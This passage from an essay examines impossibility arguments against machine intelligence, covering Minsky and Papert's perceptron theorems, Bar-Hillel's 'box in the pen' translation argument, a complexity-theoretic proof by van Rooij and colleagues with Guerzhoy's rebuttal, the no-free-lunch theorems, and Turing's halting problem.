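Step 1 is often a theorem, but step 2, the bridging premise, is a claim about the world that the theorem does not support, so the conclusion does not inherit the theorem's certainty. For example, Archimedes' principle implies that an object denser than air will fall if it starts at rest in still air. An airplane is denser than air, but it can fly because it is moving.

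In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the supposed obstacle. Some critics argue that the task is impossible for any computer, or would take any computer too long. Others argue that the network cannot represent the solution, or cannot learn it from a realistic amount of data. A fifth group holds that producing language is not a matter of computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really about what networks can learn, including some that sound like claims about what networks can represent.

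### Perceptrons

A linear threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* could compute it. Then:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t;
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t;
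- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t;
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so training cannot find any that do.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved much more general results. The machines they studied apply a set of detectors to a black-and-white picture. Each detector checks some of the picture's points and outputs 0 or 1, and a single threshold unit combines the outputs. Training changes the weights in this unit but not the detectors. A detector that checked the whole picture could compute the answer by itself, so Minsky and Papert limited how much of the picture each one could check.

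Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, which is whether the number of black points in an image is odd, only if at least one of its detectors examines every point. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

Another concerns connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. They proved that no perceptron can recognize it if each detector covers only a small region. Their proof compares four figures. Each could consist of three long parallel lines, with a short bar at each end that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one bar goes up and the other goes down. If both go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is separate.

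When both bars are up, the figure is disconnected, so the weighted total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left bar down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold, and the same is true of moving only the right bar. No detector covers both ends, so moving both bars raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same proof as for exclusive-or, with the two bars as the inputs.

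The argument still holds if a detector can examine points any distance apart. On a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, a perceptron that tests whether a figure is connected needs detectors that each examine many hundreds of points. By contrast, detectors that each examine only three points are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, because any dent puts a white point on a straight line between two black ones.

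With a second layer, threshold units can compute exclusive-or. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can subtract the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this but suspected that adding layers would be a dead end. They called this an intuitive judgment and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

Minsky and Papert had some evidence for their suspicion. Perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, which generally did well on simple problems but much worse on harder ones. Making the machines larger usually didn't help much. Minsky and Papert saw little hope of solving hard problems with detectors that nobody had chosen for the task. Backpropagation later made it practical to train the detectors along with the final weights, so that a network could develop detectors suited to its task.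 The limits of fixed detectors were therefore a poor guide to what multilayer networks could learn.

In an online comment, Minsky correctly pointed out that backpropagation doesn't refute any of the book's theorems, because nearly all of them are about whether suitable weights exist, regardless of how they are found. The mistake was applying the theorems to networks they did not cover. The course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contrast what the two proved with what others believed they had proved, such as that neural networks in general cannot compute exclusive-or. In fact, a network of three threshold units can compute it.

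### The box in the pen

An impossibility argument can also start from a principle instead of a theorem. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has just found the toy box he was looking for. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each. A reader of English immediately picks the second meaning, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

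The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A reader understands the sentence by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and the story doesn't mention their sizes. His argument was essentially this:

1. Good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world that is not in the text.
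2. A machine could have this knowledge only if people supplied it with a universal encyclopedia.
3. Nobody can supply one, because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.
4. So fully automatic translation of high quality is not feasible.

Bar-Hillel realized that people infer most of these facts about chairs when they need them, rather than storing them all. He granted that a machine might do the same, but said there was no serious proposal for making one do so in the same circumstances as a person. That was true in 1960, and it was a reason to expect no such machine soon, but it doesn't show that no such program is imaginable.

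Bar-Hillel's first premise has held up well, but the second was wrong. Language models acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict text, without anyone listing the facts for them. People seldom write that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but they write about putting toys in boxes and pens in pockets, and a model that learns to predict such sentences can pick up the relative sizes. Weaver's method also works better than he expected, if the machine has first learned from billions of other sentences.

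Current language models usually identify the pen as a playpen and translate it correctly. This sentence is a poor test, because linguists have discussed it for over sixty years and the answer is easy to find online. Less famous sentences of the same type are better evidence. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words occur together is little help. In 2019 a language model that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had trained on similar questions got about 90% of a standard set right, where guessing would get 50%. Later models did about as well without special training.

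Bar-Hillel's practical advice was much better than his claim about imaginable programs. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for fully automatic translation and build systems in which a human editor did part of the work, which was sensible advice for decades. In 1960 he ruled out full automation only for the "foreseeable future", but Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that it seemed quite certain that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of translation by qualified people, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), a machine translation researcher, broadly agreed with the critique.

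A more recent argument about learning from text failed much faster. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text (a "pure LM") has no access to what the words refer to. Guerzhoy quotes their prediction that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and that, they would argue, neither could "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, could do such sums.

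### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like machine by learning from examples of what people do. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper argues that she will still fail because the problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

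They call her problem AI-by-Learning. She receives a size limit K and samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She must find a program no longer than K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where:

- A is the algorithm that the program carries out;
- s is a situation drawn from D and written as n bits;
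- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s;
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random behavior would be human-like;
- δ(n) and ε(n) may be small, but may not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low standard. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and ten of them are human-like in any given situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

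The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each consist of a string of n bits and a label of 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

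1. Suppose some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples, and repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, a perfect program almost certainly does not.
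5. This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Intractability results like Hirahara's depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved this, and a June 2026 post on Computational Complexity says its author does not expect to live to see a proof by people or machines. But nearly all experts believe it, so the argument has weaker points than this assumption.

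Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until somebody tests it properly. They connect their proof to this conclusion with the premise that learning from human behavior is at least as hard as the problem in the proof.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the proof does not establish this. In the informal version of the problem, D describes human behavior. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the learning method has to work on whatever samples a Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. Human behavior has much more structure than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For example, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves. The proof therefore establishes only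 that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, and researchers had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are intractable to learn.

Guerzhoy's simplest objection is that the proof would work equally well for other tasks. If "human behavior" were replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the mathematics would be the same, and it would follow that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

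If a short program fits a particular distribution, a method that ignores the samples and prints that program is fast and works for that distribution. An engineer who doesn't know the program can't use this method, but its existence means that the difficulty in the theorem comes entirely from requiring one method to work for every distribution.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behavior and a proof that this behavior in particular is hard to learn. Someone might instead argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behavior must include patterns that are intractable to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads. With pencil and paper, a person could encrypt messages using a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. But neither could another person, so this would be a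 strange requirement for general intelligence.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out general intelligence in a design unlike the brain, because Dr. Ingenia's machine counts as a failure if it does not do what people do, however well it solves problems. AlphaZero learned chess without examples of human play, so a theorem about learning from human examples would not have applied to it.

A version of Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in the journal that published the original argument. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have replied. In his other 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

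This dilemma omits a third possibility, which follows from his earlier rebuttal. A problem can be intractable in general and still have easy cases, and evolution may have faced one. Intractability also describes how the work grows with problem size, so one success at one size does not contradict it. The existence of people is therefore little evidence about whether P equals NP.

### All possible problems

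Critics sometimes argue that no general learner can exist, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In the version for learning, every method has the same average accuracy on unseen examples when all possible problems are weighted equally.

Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels, each 0 or 1, for seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Exactly two functions fit those labels, one that gives the eighth string a 0 and one that gives it a 1. If both are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, however clever the learner is.

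The theorem is correct, but it counts against a design only with the bridging premise that real problems are like a random choice from all possible ones. Almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label the 20-bit strings with 0s and 1s, and fewer than one in 10^301 has a description even 1,000 bits shorter than the complete list of labels. In a world made of such problems, people could not learn anything either. As Guerzhoy points out, a good model exists for any computable function, and a learning method can do well if its built-in biases suit the problems it is given. The theorem does refute the claim that a method will learn well whatever the world is like, but a design program needs only the much weaker claim that its method suits the world we live in.

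### An impossibility argument that works

A theorem shows that a design cannot work only if the idealized system is at least as capable as any real system of that kind and the idealized task is no harder than the real one. The argument about perceptrons fails the first condition, because a network with trainable layers can do things that a perceptron cannot. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to meet both conditions by giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a low standard, but they also made her task harder by letting D be almost anything. Shieber's argument against Block's lookup table meets both conditions, because he rounded up the storage capacity of the universe.

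The task must also be something that general intelligence requires. A good check is whether the argument would also rule out people or a machine that already works.

Alan Turing's 1936 work on uncomputable functions provides a limit that applies to every design. In its modern form, it concerns a program that could tell, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop or run forever:

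1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it H.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that receives the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. Whatever H outputs about it, Contrary does the opposite.
4. H is therefore wrong in at least one case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

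The only bridging premise here is that the system runs on a digital computer. Turing's idealized computer has unlimited memory and time, so a real computer cannot do anything that the idealized one cannot. The limit applies to neural networks, symbolic reasoners, and designs nobody has thought of yet. The proof does not depend on a list, unlike Kelvin's argument, which failed because his list of energy sources was missing one.

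The result does not show that machines can't be generally intelligent, because general intelligence does not require solving every problem. People can't always tell whether a program will stop either. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check these numbers in order and stop at the first exception. If people could always tell whether a program would stop, mathematicians would have settled the conjecture in the eighteenth century.

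John Lucas and Roger Penrose nevertheless used a related theorem to argue that mathematicians can do something no machine can. Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent set of axioms that a program could list can prove every truth about whole numbers. For any such set, a mathematician can construct a statement that the axioms cannot prove but that is true if they are consistent. But the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent to know that the statement is true, and nobody has shown that people can always recognize consistency. The essay *Paradigms for computation* uses their argument as an example of how a rigorous theorem can mislead people about machines.

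Uncomputability rules out one design, AIXI in its exact form. Calculating its weights would take a program like H, so nobody can build it, however fast computers become. The approximations its supporters build are ordinary programs with limited time and memory, so an argument that these programs cannot become generally intelligent would need a different theorem.
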